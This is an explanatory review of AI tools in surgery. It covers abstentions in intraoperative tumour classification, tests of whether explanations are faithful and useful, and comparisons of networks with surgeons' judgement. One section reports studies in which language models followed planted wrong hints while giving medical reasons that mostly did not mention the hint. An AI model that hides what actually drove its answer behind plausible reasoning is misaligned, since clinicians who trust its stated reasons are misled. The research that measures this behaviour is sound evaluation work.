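The best response to an unclear result depends on its cause. If there is too little data, the laboratory can keep sequencing. Vermeulen and colleagues typically had 10,000–20,000 DNA reads an hour after the sample arrived and 40,000–60,000 after 90 minutes. If the sample contains little tumour, more sequencing probably won't help, because it did not in their simulations. The surgeon should instead send a piece from another spot, preferably early enough for a second run to finish. A high score for normal tissue, which the team also counts as an unclear result, suggests that the sample contains little tumour, and the pathologist can confirm this under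 the microscope. If the tumour belongs to a class missing from the training data, neither more sequencing nor another sample will help.

In all these cases, the decision goes back to the surgeon and the pathologist. Deferring to them improves accuracy only if they do better than the network would have on the same cases. Of the 415 external runs, 155 fell below the threshold, and Sturgeon's top answer was wrong in 24 of those (15%). Pathologists therefore need an error rate below 15% on these tumours, which may be harder than average for them too. A hospital should follow up every abstention and record whether the frozen section was right, because evaluating only the answered cases would leave out the most difficult ones.

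If the diagnosis is still in doubt when the surgeon reaches tissue that controls movement or speech, the surgeon usually stops. Bastiaan Tops, who heads a laboratory at the Princess Máxima Center, explains in Practical Patient Care that uncertain surgeons tend to be more conservative, which means a second operation for some patients. Stopping is generally sensible because a surgeon can remove more tumour later but can't put brain tissue back. The case for stopping is weaker if AT/RT is a strong possibility, because that tumour grows very quickly. Eelkman Rooda and colleagues warn that uncertainty may make surgeons too cautious in the cases that most need complete removal.

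The laboratory can try again to classify the tumour after the operation. Feinberg-Gorenshtein, Grunwald and colleagues (2025), in *Brain tumor classification from FFPE samples using nanopore methylation sequencing*, had pathologists mark the tumour-rich areas on stained slides, then extracted DNA only from those areas and ran Sturgeon on it. Preparing the slides takes a day or two, and the remaining steps take about seven hours. The result comes too late for the first operation but could help decide whether the patient needs a second.

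The team can prepare for an abstention by listing the likely diagnoses before surgery and agreeing how much to remove for each. If the plan is the same for all of them, an abstention doesn't affect the surgery, and the hospital could skip the test and save the $700–1,200 that Eelkman Rooda and colleagues estimate for each one. If the plans differ, the surgeon and the family should agree beforehand where to stop if the test gives no diagnosis.

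## Testing whether an explanation is faithful and useful

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what determined the network's output, and useful if clinicians make better decisions with it than without it. Developers need to test faithfulness and usefulness separately, because an explanation can pass one test and fail the other.

Suppose a network judges from video whether the surgeon has reached the critical view of safety in gallbladder surgery. Surgeons usually place metal clips soon after reaching it, so the network has learned to output "yes" whenever a clip is in the picture. A faithful heatmap would highlight the clip, which would look absurd and give the surgeon a reason to ignore the network. An unfaithful heatmap might highlight the duct and the artery instead and look convincing.

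Asking surgeons whether an explanation looks right is a poor test of faithfulness. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022) had six neurosurgeons rate how closely heatmaps of brain tumours matched their own judgement, and correctly described this as a measure of plausibility. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) cites a review of 213 heart studies, almost half of which did not evaluate their explanations at all.

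### Heatmaps and feature scores

A saliency map colours the parts of an image that most affected the output. The simplest version calculates, for each pixel, how much the network's score would change if that pixel changed slightly. SmoothGrad averages this over many copies of the image with random noise added. Grad-CAM does a similar calculation in one of the network's later layers, which gives a coarser map.

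Saliency maps show where the network was sensitive but not what it responded to there. A bright patch on the edge of a tumour could reflect the tumour's shape, its brightness or the swelling around it. This may partly explain why pituitary surgeons rated the maps no better than the plain outlines.

SHAP is the most common method for explaining predictions based on patient records. It divides a prediction among the facts that went into it. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk of a complication for the average patient, but 40% for an 80-year-old with poor kidney function who needs an emergency operation. The table shows the model's average prediction when it has only some of these facts.

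| Facts known | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Age | 14% |
| Kidney function | 16% |
| Emergency | 20% |
| Age and kidney function | 20% |
| Age and emergency | 24% |
| Kidney function and emergency | 36% |
| All three | 40% |

SHAP reveals the facts one at a time, in every possible order, and records how many percentage points each one adds.

| Order | Age | Kidney function | Emergency |
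|---|---|---|---|
| Age, kidneys, emergency | 4 | 6 | 20 |
| Age, emergency, kidneys | 4 | 16 | 10 |
| Kidneys, age, emergency | 4 | 6 | 20 |
| Kidneys, emergency, age | 4 | 6 | 20 |
| Emergency, age, kidneys | 4 | 16 | 10 |
| Emergency, kidneys, age | 4 | 16 | 10 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 4 | 11 | 15 |

The three averages add up to 30, the gap between this patient's risk and the average. In general, for $n$ facts, the SHAP value of fact $i$ is

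$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{o} [v(S_o \cup \{i\}) - v(S_o)]$

Here $o$ runs through all possible orders, $S_o$ is the set of facts revealed before $i$, and $v$ is the average prediction when only those facts are known. Three facts have six orders, but 20 facts have more than two quintillion, so the software uses shortcuts or samples only some of the orders.

*Understanding and Predicting Cognitive Improvement of Young Adults in Ischemic Stroke Rehabilitation* used SHAP to describe its models' "inner rationale". SHAP only summarises how the output responds to the inputs, so this description overstates what it shows. In the example, poor kidney function adds 6 points to the prediction if it is included before the fact that the operation is an emergency, and 16 if it is included after. SHAP averages the two and reports 11. If the software replaced this patient's kidney result with typical ones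 and kept the other facts, the prediction would fall by 16 points, not 11.

The 11 also does not measure how much treating the kidneys would help. The complication model described earlier relied heavily on whether anyone had recorded a patient's body mass index, and a SHAP chart would faithfully show that. SHAP software also has to treat some facts about a patient as unknown. It usually replaces them with values from other patients, which can produce combinations that no real patient has. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* says that studies of heart surgery now routinely report SHAP, but warns that such explanations can be unstable.

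### Similar cases, surgical concepts and readable models

A system can also show past cases that resemble the current one. Some systems find these cases in a separate search after the network has produced its answer. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, used a network that estimates the age of a fetus by comparing parts of an ultrasound scan with parts of its training images. Because this comparison is part of the calculation, it is more likely than a separate search to reflect how the network reached its estimate. But the network's measure of similarity may differ from a clinician's, and two scans might match because of the machine's settings.

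Other explanations use concepts that surgeons already know. A network that assesses the critical view of safety can report separately whether the surgeon has cleared the fat, freed the lower part of the gallbladder from the liver, and left only two structures entering the gallbladder. The surgeon can check each answer against the tissue. If a simple rule requires all three, the explanation shows exactly how the system reached its verdict. If the verdict comes from a separate output that uses the whole picture, the three answers may have had little influence on it. A developer can test this by changing one answer and checking whether the verdict changes. Even with a strict rule, the network could be relying on a clip in the image to produce any of the three answers. Nicolson and colleagues note that people usually have to define and label the concepts in advance, which takes a lot of expert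 time.

Some models, such as a point score or a short decision tree, are simple enough to read in full. *Unveiling the Algorithm*, a review of explainable AI in surgery (Lopes, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025), calls these models inherently interpretable. They need no separate explanation, so faithfulness isn't in doubt. But a readable model can still be wrong. The five-group tree for choosing a heart valve procedure is easy to follow, but the evidence for its advice is weak. Models that work directly on video can't be readable in this way, because a surgeon couldn't make sense of a rule about 786,432 pixel values.

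A language model can explain its answer in fluent medical prose, which is the easiest kind of explanation to read. These explanations are also hard to verify, because the model can write a plausible justification for almost any answer.

### Scrambling the network

One test of faithfulness is to replace the network's learned parameters with random numbers. This erases what the network learned about anatomy, so a map that explained the original network should change a great deal. If the map stays the same, it mostly reflects the image, perhaps by tracing edges. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes this check and a related one, in which the developer retrains the network on shuffled labels. Two older methods, guided backpropagation and deconvolution, are known to fail the first check.

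Newer explanation methods can also fail the randomisation test. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of an image network and compared the explanation maps from before and after. For a method called SplitLRP, the maps' similarity was about 0.99 on one measure and 1.00 on another, where 1 means identical. For an ordinary saliency map, the values ranged from 0.19 to 0.42.

The result can depend on how the developer measures similarity. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tested explanations on medical images. For one kind of map, only 10.9% of the most highlighted tenth of the image was the same after randomisation, about what chance would produce. Yet the maps scored 0.963 on cosine similarity, a common measure, which on its own would look like a clear failure. Smooth maps with no negative values tend to have a high cosine similarity whatever they highlight. A surgeon mostly looks at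 the brightest areas, so the overlap there is probably the better measure.

Passing the test shows only that a map depends on the network in some way. The map could still highlight the wrong things.

### Deleting what the map highlights

A more direct test removes the highlighted parts of the image, starting with those brightest on the map, and records how quickly the network's confidence falls. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall faster than when parts are removed at random. The insertion test instead starts with an empty image and restores the brightest parts first.

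Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, ran both tests on seven kinds of saliency map for a network that classifies breast MRI scans. They scored each deletion test by the network's average confidence as they removed more of the image, so a lower score is better.

| How the parts were removed | Random order | Gradient Attention Rollout | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
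| Painted black | 0.355 | 0.346 | 0.347 |
| Painted in the scan's darkest shade | 0.476 | 0.327 | 0.323 |
| Hidden inside the network | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

The best maps were barely better than a random order with black paint, but clearly better with the other two methods. The team's black was far darker than anything in the test scans, so the network's confidence probably fell because the image looked strange, regardless of where the paint was. Hiding the parts inside the network avoids this problem, and Poolpol and colleagues consider it the most principled choice.

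The same problem would arise in surgical video, where a black square over the cystic duct would be unlike anything in the network's training data. Developers should use at least two methods of removal and always include a random order for comparison. The breast study is limited because its network classified only 57% of the test scans correctly, but it again shows that a map's appearance reveals little about its faithfulness. In the study's example of a cancer, all the maps designed to explain a particular diagnosis highlighted the tumour, although their deletion scores across the test set differed widely.

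### Planting a shortcut

The tests so far are all limited because nobody knows what the network really used. A developer can get around this by training a network to use a known feature.

1. Add a small mark to the corner of every training image that shows a tumour, and to no others.
2. Train the network on these images.
3. Add the mark to images without a tumour. If the network now reports tumours, it is relying on the mark.
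4. Check whether the explanation highlights the mark.

An explanation that highlights healthy-looking tissue instead of the mark has failed. This test is limited because the developer knows where to look. A surgeon who doesn't suspect a shortcut might not notice a highlighted corner, and Nicolson and colleagues cite earlier work in which explanations were ineffective at revealing such false clues. A better test is to show the explanations to people who don't know about the mark and count how many find it.

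### Whether a language model's reasons match its answer

Researchers have adapted the deletion and shortcut tests to language models. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness the clearest gap in how researchers evaluate clinical reasoning. The paper argues that only an intervention can measure faithfulness, because a model can give complete and correct reasons that had no influence on its answer.

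In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 on 100 medical exam questions. Each model gave an answer and up to five reasons, with the words from the question that supported each one. The team then blanked out those words, one reason at a time, and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer.

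*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) reports a similar test of six mostly smaller models on 150 questions. The models cited several clinical concepts for each answer, and removing one of these concepts from the question changed the answer 23.3% of the time (21% when the original answer was right and 40% when it was wrong). MiniMax and MedGemma agreed on 94% of answers but shared only 9% of the concepts they cited. Bolla and colleagues conclude that models often reach right answers through shortcuts and justify them afterwards.

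That may be true, but the deletion test can't show it. Exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis. If a patient has fever, pain in the lower right abdomen and a swollen appendix on a scan, a good surgeon would be right to give the fever as a reason for diagnosing appendicitis, even though they would make the same diagnosis without it. Easy questions probably have more spare clues, which could explain why right answers were harder to change. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing one reason at a time gives only a lower bound on how much the reasons matter.

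A changed answer doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful either. Bolla and colleagues also reworded the questions without removing anything. Rewording changed the answer of OpenBioLLM, the weakest model, 51% of the time, while removing a concept it had cited changed the answer 28% of the time. For three of the six models, rewording changed the answer at least as often as deletion did. Some of the cited concepts may therefore have seemed to matter only because the model's answers change easily. The test needs a control in which the researcher removes an irrelevant phrase of similar length.

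The evidence from planted shortcuts is stronger. Afolabi and colleagues added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" to each question. When the hint was wrong, the models chose the hinted answer 74–85% of the time. ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 92% to 27%, Claude's from 86% to 17% and Gemini's from 89% to 15%. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their reasons. Claude mentioned it in about half of these cases, but followed it about as often as the others did.

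A surgeon reading those reasons would see a medical argument for a wrong answer and no sign of where the answer came from. Medical records also contain hints, such as a referral letter that says "probable gallstones", but these are less forceful than an explicit instruction about the right answer. These models also date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

Models may also acknowledge some influences more often than others. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1, tested on 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A hospital should therefore test a model with the kinds of misleading information found in its own records, because a good result on one kind may not apply to the rest.

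### Sixty-three clinicians and their blood orders

Whether an explanation is useful depends on what clinicians do with it. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025) tested 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery. For each imaginary patient, they made a decision, saw the system's advice and then decided again. Each participant used three versions of the system, with six patients per version, in an order that varied between participants.

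The study measured how far they moved towards the advice, using the weight of advice:

$\text{WOA} = \frac{\text{final decision} - \text{first decision}}{\text{advice} - \text{first decision}}$

If a surgeon plans to order 2 units of blood, the system advises 6, and the surgeon settles on 4, the weight of advice is 0.5. A value of 0 means the surgeon ignored the advice, and 1 means the surgeon fully adopted it.

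| What the clinicians saw | Weight of advice | Trust (out of 40) | Usability (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result only | 0.50 | 25.8 | 60.3 |
| Result with SHAP | 0.61 | 28.9 | 68.5 |
| Result with SHAP and a clinical explanation | 0.73 | 31.0 | 72.7 |

Clinicians followed the advice most when a clinical explanation accompanied the SHAP values, so many seem to want a SHAP chart translated for them. The effect was less clear among clinicians in surgical departments. Their weight of advice was 0.48, 0.50 and 0.58 for the three versions, and the differences could easily be due to chance, although their trust rose about as much as everyone else's. The subgroup was small, so a real effect is still possible.

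These figures don't show that any patient would have received a better blood order. Suppose the patient in the example needed only the 2 units that the surgeon first planned. A weight of advice of 0.5 leads to an order of 4 units, and 0.73 leads to nearly 5, so the more persuasive explanation would have made the decision worse.

A study has to include wrong advice, and report the results for it separately, to show whether an explanation helps clinicians or only persuades them. For example, an imaginary test might have 100 yes-or-no decisions, with correct advice on 90 of them.

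| Display | Right advice followed (of 90) | Wrong advice followed (of 10) | Advice followed in total | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 80 | 5 | 85 | 85 |
| With a persuasive explanation | 86 | 10 | 96 | 86 |
| With an informative explanation | 86 | 2 | 88 | 94 |

Clinicians accept the system's advice most often when they see the persuasive explanation, but they make only one more correct decision and no longer catch any of the system's errors. If the test had included only correct advice, the two explanations would have looked equally good.

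### Explanations for wrong advice

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Twenty-one collected only expert checks or opinions, and just four took place in real or nearly real clinical care.

Experiments that gave clinicians wrong advice have had mostly discouraging results for heatmaps. In the largest one the review describes, with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, heatmaps did not reduce reliance on wrong suggestions, either alone or with numerical details. The researchers had drawn these explanations by hand, so an unfaithful method can't account for the result. An eye-tracking study found that physicians looked no more closely at explanations when the advice was unsafe. Haas and colleagues cite another experiment in which heatmaps made radiologists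 more accurate overall but less likely to overrule the system when it was wrong. Nicolson and colleagues cite one on antidepressants in which explanations for wrong predictions made clinicians' choices worse.

Ud Din and colleagues found better results for similar cases and for clinical concepts. In one study of 16 clinicians, showing similar cases improved accuracy without making them complacent. In another, ten clinicians were more accurate, and their trust better matched the system's performance, when they saw the evidence for and against a diagnosis. The reviewers suggest that comparing alternatives makes people think, whereas they only have to look at a heatmap. This is plausible, but the studies are small, and the review describes the largest favourable one, with 118 participants, mainly in terms of trust and satisfaction.

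Showing clinicians similar cases helped less in the ultrasound study by Nicolson and colleagues. Ten clinicians estimated the age of a fetus from images, and their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the network's estimate. Adding similar cases as explanations lowered the error to 14.3 days, a difference that could be due to chance. The network's own average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have been more accurate if they had always used its estimate.

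Individual participants also differed widely from the average. One participant's agreement with the network rose from 49% to 98% when the explanations appeared, and another's fell from 97% to 69%. Some participants became less accurate. Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit. A hospital that tests an explanation on only a few enthusiastic surgeons may therefore learn little about how its other surgeons will respond.

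### Neurosurgeons grading gliomas

The most relevant experiment for surgeons is by Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*. They asked 35 neurosurgeons in Canada, 21 of them residents, to judge from MRI scans whether a brain tumour was a glioblastoma or a lower-grade glioma. Each surgeon was to read 25 scans, but six dropped out before finishing. For each scan, the surgeons gave their own answer, answered again after seeing the network's prediction, and gave a final answer after seeing a heatmap. The heatmaps were made with SmoothGrad, which the team chose from 16 methods because it did best in their tests of faithfulness.

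The surgeons' average accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the network's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and the heatmap. The 0.8-point gain from adding the heatmap could easily be chance. The network's own accuracy on these scans was 88%, so surgeons using it were about as accurate as the network by itself.

The counts of individual decisions show why. They pool decisions from all the surgeons, including those who dropped out, so the totals differ slightly from the averages above.

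| What the surgeon had seen | Right when the network was right (of 670) | Right when the network was wrong (of 89) |
|---|---|---|
| Scan only | 576 (86%) | 50 (56%) |
| Scan and prediction | 612 (91%) | 42 (47%) |
| Scan, prediction and heatmap | 616 (92%) | 43 (48%) |

After seeing the network's prediction, surgeons changed 36 decisions from wrong to right and eight from right to wrong. The heatmap should have helped them reverse those eight errors, but it had little effect. Among the 89 decisions where the network was wrong, the heatmap led to three changes for the better and two for the worse.

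Jin and colleagues blame the content of the heatmaps, which showed important regions without describing any clinical feature or giving a reason. Surgeons also couldn't use a map's plausibility to judge the prediction. On average, they rated the map for one correct prediction 3.1 out of 10 and the map for another that counted as wrong 6.7, although the team has doubts about the recorded diagnosis in the second case.

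The design may have understated the heatmap's value. Surgeons saw it only after answering twice, and people don't like to change their minds repeatedly. The network was wrong on only three of the 25 scans, so the results depend heavily on those three patients. A better trial would include more wrong predictions and randomly assign some surgeons to see the prediction and heatmap together. Even so, the heatmap was a relatively faithful explanation but failed the test of usefulness.

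### Whether surgeons need explanations at all

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that developers should build readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. An explanation added afterwards can't match the model in every case, because if it did, it could replace the model. Users can't tell in which cases the two differ. Rudin also argued that readable models are often about as accurate as complex ones on well-organised records.

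The evidence from surgery is mixed on how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model. In the British heart surgery data described earlier, the best new models ranked patients only slightly better than EuroSCORE II, and a hospital might reasonably accept slightly worse ranking to have a formula it can read. But the neural network that predicted nine complications was far better than logistic regression at predicting death. A developer working with patient records should build a readable model first and use a network only if it does clearly better on new patients. For video, the closest option to a readable model is a network that identifies surgical concepts and combines them by a readable rule.

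In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued instead that current explanation methods are a false hope for individual decisions. They recommended "rigorous internal and external validation" (quoted by Nicolson and colleagues) as a more direct route to the same goals. Afolabi and colleagues cite the same paper on the danger that explanations create an illusion of humanlike reasoning. The experiments with wrong advice mostly support Ghassemi and colleagues' view, at least for heatmaps.

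Many clinicians disagree. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* argues that surgeons cannot reasonably act on a risk estimate they can't question. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* gives the example of a warning that a patient has a 78% chance of low blood pressure after the anaesthetic. Clinicians can't tell from the number alone what to change, but a list of factors might point to the dose of the anaesthetic. According to the paper, nobody has yet shown that acting on such lists improves outcomes.

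Lopes and colleagues go further and call explainability a prerequisite for responsible innovation in surgery. But they concede that a tool with only coarse explanations may deserve trust if it has been thoroughly validated, and that no explanation can make up for biased data.

The reply is strongest on errors in individual cases. Validation shows how often a system is wrong, but not whether it is wrong about a particular patient. If a predicted risk of 40% depends on a kidney result from before the patient's transplant, a surgeon who sees that can reject the prediction at once. Rahman and colleagues interviewed 14 intensive care clinicians, and half said that explanations could relieve mental overload or prompt a safety check. However, a surgeon could catch an outdated result without SHAP, from a plain list of the inputs and their dates. Such a list can't misrepresent the model's reasoning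 because it makes no claim about it.

Both sides can therefore agree that a hospital should require validation whether or not the system gives explanations, and should always show the inputs. They can also agree that it should add a heatmap, a SHAP chart or written reasons only if a test that includes wrong advice shows that its own clinicians catch more errors with them, because an explanation that raises trust without helping clinicians catch errors could do harm.

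Apart from any legal duty to show the basis of the advice, surgeons also have to answer to patients. A patient who asks "Why is my risk so high?" usually wants a medical reason, but a SHAP value only describes the model. The surgeon can truthfully say that the model's estimate rose because of the patient's kidney function. The surgeon would need separate evidence to say that the kidneys will cause the complication, or that treating them would lower the risk by 11 points.

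## Comparing the network with surgeons' own judgement

Hospitals already get predictions and advice from their surgeons, so a network is worth adding only if it is more accurate than the surgeons or tends to make different mistakes. In a fair comparison, the network and the surgeons have the same information and the same time to answer the same question, and their answers are checked against something other than the opinion of the surgeons taking part. Published comparisons often fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

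### Conditions that are easy to break

*Comparing Clinical Judgment with MySurgeryRisk Algorithm for Preoperative Risk Assessment* (Brennan, Puri and colleagues, 2018) tested an early version of MySurgeryRisk against 20 intensive care doctors in Florida. The doctors read written summaries of 150 past patients and estimated the risk of six complications. Their AUCs ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.69, and the algorithm did significantly better on five of the six. But the doctors had never met these patients, and a surgeon who has watched someone struggle onto the examination couch has information that a summary leaves out. *Predictive accuracy of surgeon gestalt for adverse postoperative outcomes* (Yang, Mullan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 studies of surgeons' predictions. The study in which a risk calculator had the largest advantage in predicting deaths also used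 written cases.

Written cases are still useful for testing whether the surgeon or the network makes better use of the same facts. To learn whether a hospital would benefit from the network, researchers should let surgeons examine their patients as usual.

Asking surgeons a vague question can also make their predictions look less accurate than they are. In one heart surgery study that Yang and colleagues discuss, surgeons estimated the risk of death without knowing what period the estimate should cover. They predicted nearly twice as many deaths as occurred within 30 days, but only 9% more than occurred within 180 days. They may have been estimating the risk over a period longer than 30 days, and doing so fairly accurately.

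According to the American College of Surgeons, researchers at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center texted surgeons just before an operation to ask whether the patient's risk was below average, average or above average. The timing was excellent, but three possible answers can't separate patients as finely as a percentage can. Yang and colleagues give the surgeons' AUC in this study as 0.70 and the calculator's as 0.83. The surgeons' answers covered 216 patients and the calculator data covered 9,182, so the two AUCs were not measured on the same group.

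Timing can tilt the comparison towards either the network or the surgeon. A network that uses measurements from the operation has an advantage over a surgeon who made a prediction the day before. But a surgeon answering a survey may have minutes to consider a choice that would take seconds in a real operation.

The reference standard needs particular care when it consists of experts' labels or opinions, as it usually does for anatomy and treatment plans. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) describes LungSurg, a network that identified lung anatomy on video about as well as senior surgeons and with higher sensitivity, meaning it missed less. If surgeons' labels are the standard, a surgeon who disagrees with a mistaken label is counted as wrong. The people who set the standard should at least be different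 from the surgeons under test, and should finish before they see the network's output.

### Recognition, analysis and slowing down

Much of the research on expert decisions under pressure goes back to the psychologist Gary Klein, who studied fire commanders in the 1980s. The commanders rarely compared options. They usually recognised a situation as a familiar type, thought of a response that had worked before and imagined carrying it out to see whether it would fail. Surgeons seem to make many decisions this way during an operation. Recognition is fast and mostly reliable, but it fails when an unusual case looks like an ordinary one. The visual illusion behind most bile duct injuries is a failure of this kind.

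Before an operation, surgeons have more time for deliberate analysis. Yang and colleagues describe prediction as collecting facts, weighing them and perhaps adjusting the result up or down. The surgeon may do this consciously or experience only a gut feeling. Surgeons can't always tell what influenced their judgement, so interviews are limited evidence of those influences. Of the 32 surgeons and trainees whom Gunaratnam and Bernstein interviewed, 29 said that higher pay for one procedure would not cloud their own judgement, although some knew of colleagues whose judgement it had clouded.

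The Toronto surgeon Carol-anne Moulton and her colleagues studied how surgeons switch from automatic to effortful thinking, which they called "slowing down when you should". Experienced surgeons do much of an operation almost automatically, then make this switch at a dangerous step or when something looks wrong. They may plan the switch or make it in response to a surprise. They might stop completely, ask for quiet or just concentrate harder.

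A comparison that uses only textbook cases tests recognition, which is probably where surgeons need the least help. Researchers should also include cases where experts slow down, and check whether the network's confidence falls at the same points. If it stays at 98% when every surgeon has stopped to look again, the network has failed to detect something they noticed.

### Surgeons rank patients well but expect too many deaths

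Surgeons are fairly good at telling which patients are most likely to die. Their AUC for death soon after surgery ranged from 0.70 to 0.90 in the eight studies for which Yang and colleagues report it. For complications in general, it ranged from 0.64 to 0.78.

Surgeons' calibration is worse. In five of the six studies that allowed the calculation, they predicted roughly 1.5 to 2.2 times as many deaths as occurred. Yang and colleagues suggest that surgeons may be thinking about the longer term, being cautious, or remembering deaths more vividly than recoveries. In one study, however, surgeons predicted 29% too many deaths after planned operations but 21% too few after emergencies, where underestimating the risk could leave a very sick patient on an ordinary ward. For complications, some groups of surgeons predicted too many and others too few.

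Risk calculators ranked patients by risk somewhat better than surgeons did. In every study of deaths, at least one calculator had a higher AUC than the surgeons. Where calculators did better, the average difference was 0.05. Some calculators had an unfair advantage because researchers built and tested them on the same group of patients. No study found a significant difference for complications. Only two studies in the review tested AI tools. In one, the tool had an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.84 for surgeons working from written cases. In the other, the tool had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.92 for the surgeon, but that comparison involved one surgeon and 25 patients.

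A risk calculator can also be badly wrong. *Predictive validity of the ACS-NSQIP surgical risk calculator in geriatric patients* covers 242 older patients who had lower back surgery. The calculator, which is widely used by American surgeons, predicted a complication rate of 13.7%, but the actual rate was 43.8%.

*Developing and validating subjective and objective risk-assessment measures for predicting mortality* (Wong, Harris and colleagues, 2020) is the best large comparison of clinical judgement with a risk calculator. During one week in each of three countries, teams at 274 hospitals chose one of six ranges for each patient's risk of dying within 30 days. For 17,845 patients, the teams used only clinical judgement or a simple grade of general fitness. Those estimates had an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.90 for SORT, a short risk calculator, and the difference could easily be due to chance.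 The teams may have included anaesthetists as well as surgeons.

The teams' estimates were too high on average, but the answer scale may explain part of this. The lowest range was "below 1%", which Wong and colleagues counted as 0.5%. A team that correctly thought a healthy patient had a 0.2% risk would therefore appear to have overestimated it.

Combining judgement with the calculator worked better than either alone, with an AUC of 0.92. The combined formula is

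$\ln\frac{R}{1-R} = -6.403 + 0.0403\,S + c$

Here $R$ is the risk of death, $S$ is SORT's prediction as a percentage, and $c$ depends on the range that the team chose. If SORT predicts 5%, the formula gives these results:

| Team's estimate | Value of $c$ | Combined risk |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 0 | 0.2% |
| 2.6–5% | 2.365 | 2.1% |
| 10.1–50% | 4.156 | 11% |

The formula gives clinicians' judgement a lot of weight. Wong and colleagues suggest that clinicians take account of things SORT omits, such as frailty and the difficulty of the operation. They tested the formula only by resampling the patients they had used to build it. A later study of leg amputations, which Yang and colleagues include, had less favourable results. Its combined version of SORT had an AUC of 0.77, better than SORT alone at 0.72 but slightly below the senior surgeons' 0.79. The combined version's average prediction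 was much closer to the actual death rate than the surgeons'.

### MySurgeryRisk against surgeons

*Performance of a Machine Learning Algorithm Using Electronic Health Record Data* (Ren, Loftus and colleagues, 2022) compared a later version of MySurgeryRisk with surgeons' predictions for 100 cases. This version used many decision trees rather than a neural network.

| Complication | Surgeons' AUC | Model's AUC |
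|---|---|---|
| Long stay in intensive care | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Wound complications | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Neurological complications | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Long time on a ventilator | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Acute kidney injury | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Sepsis | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Heart and circulation problems | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Blood clots in the veins | 0.60 | 0.92 |

Of the eight complications, the model predicted four better than surgeons did, and surgeons predicted the other four better. Only the model's advantage on blood clots was significant (P = 0.02). Even if there were no real differences, eight independent comparisons would produce at least one result this strong about 15% of the time. It is still plausible that a model could help predict blood clots, since surgeons were hardly better than chance at it.

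The paper describes the model's accuracy as matching that of surgeons, but 100 cases are too few to show this. The 95% interval for the surgeons' AUC on ventilation is 0.44 to 1.00. The surgeons may have scored high for intensive care because they help decide which patients go there and for how long.

These surgeons predicted intensive care and kidney injury far better than the doctors in the earlier Florida study, who worked from written summaries. Differences between the two groups of patients could explain some of this gap, and so could what surgeons learn by meeting their patients.

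Surgeons can also improve their predictions without a network. Yang and colleagues describe a study in which surgeons predicted complications, learned what had actually happened and then made predictions for a second set of patients. Their AUC rose from 0.78 to 0.90. The second set may have been easier to predict, but the gain is larger than most calculators achieve over surgeons. A hospital should probably try giving surgeons this feedback before it buys a prediction system, especially as surgeons who saw the MySurgeryRisk prototype asked for a record of their own results. More experience alone is less certain to help. Senior surgeons predicted better than trainees in three of the four studies that compared their AUCs, and worse in the other.

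### Surgeons disagree about whether to operate

*Surgeon Perception of Risk and Benefit in the Decision to Operate* describes a survey in which a national sample of 767 surgeons read the same four cases, including a bowel obstruction and a case of appendicitis, chosen because the best treatment was uncertain. Depending on the case, 49% to 85% of the surgeons would have operated. They also estimated the chances of recovery and serious complications with and without surgery, and even on the estimate with the narrowest range, answers ranged from 4% to 100%. Differences in these estimates explained 39% of the variation in decisions, so better predictions might reduce the disagreement but probably would not end it.

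Surgeons' beliefs can differ even more than the decisions based on them. In *Substantial Variation in Decision Making to Perform Subacromial Decompression Surgery*, shoulder surgeons considered the same four cases, and between 4% and 25% would have operated, depending on the case. Those who would operate typically put the chance of benefit at 70–79%, while the others put it at 15–29%. Surgeons also differ over how to operate. Gunaratnam and Bernstein gave one case to nine neurosurgeons and got six different plans, and six orthopaedic surgeons produced six different plans for another.

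This makes it hard to interpret a claim that a network matches experts. Suppose a case has two options and researchers compare the network's answer with one randomly chosen surgeon's.

| Surgeons who would operate | Two random surgeons agree | A system that gives the majority's answer agrees with a random surgeon |
|---|---|---|
| 49% | 50% | 51% |
| 85% | 75% | 85% |

In the first case, no system could agree with surgeons much more often than a coin toss would, however good its advice. In the second, a system could agree with surgeons more often than they agree with each other just by giving the most common answer. An agreement rate therefore means little unless researchers also report how often individual surgeons meet the same standard.

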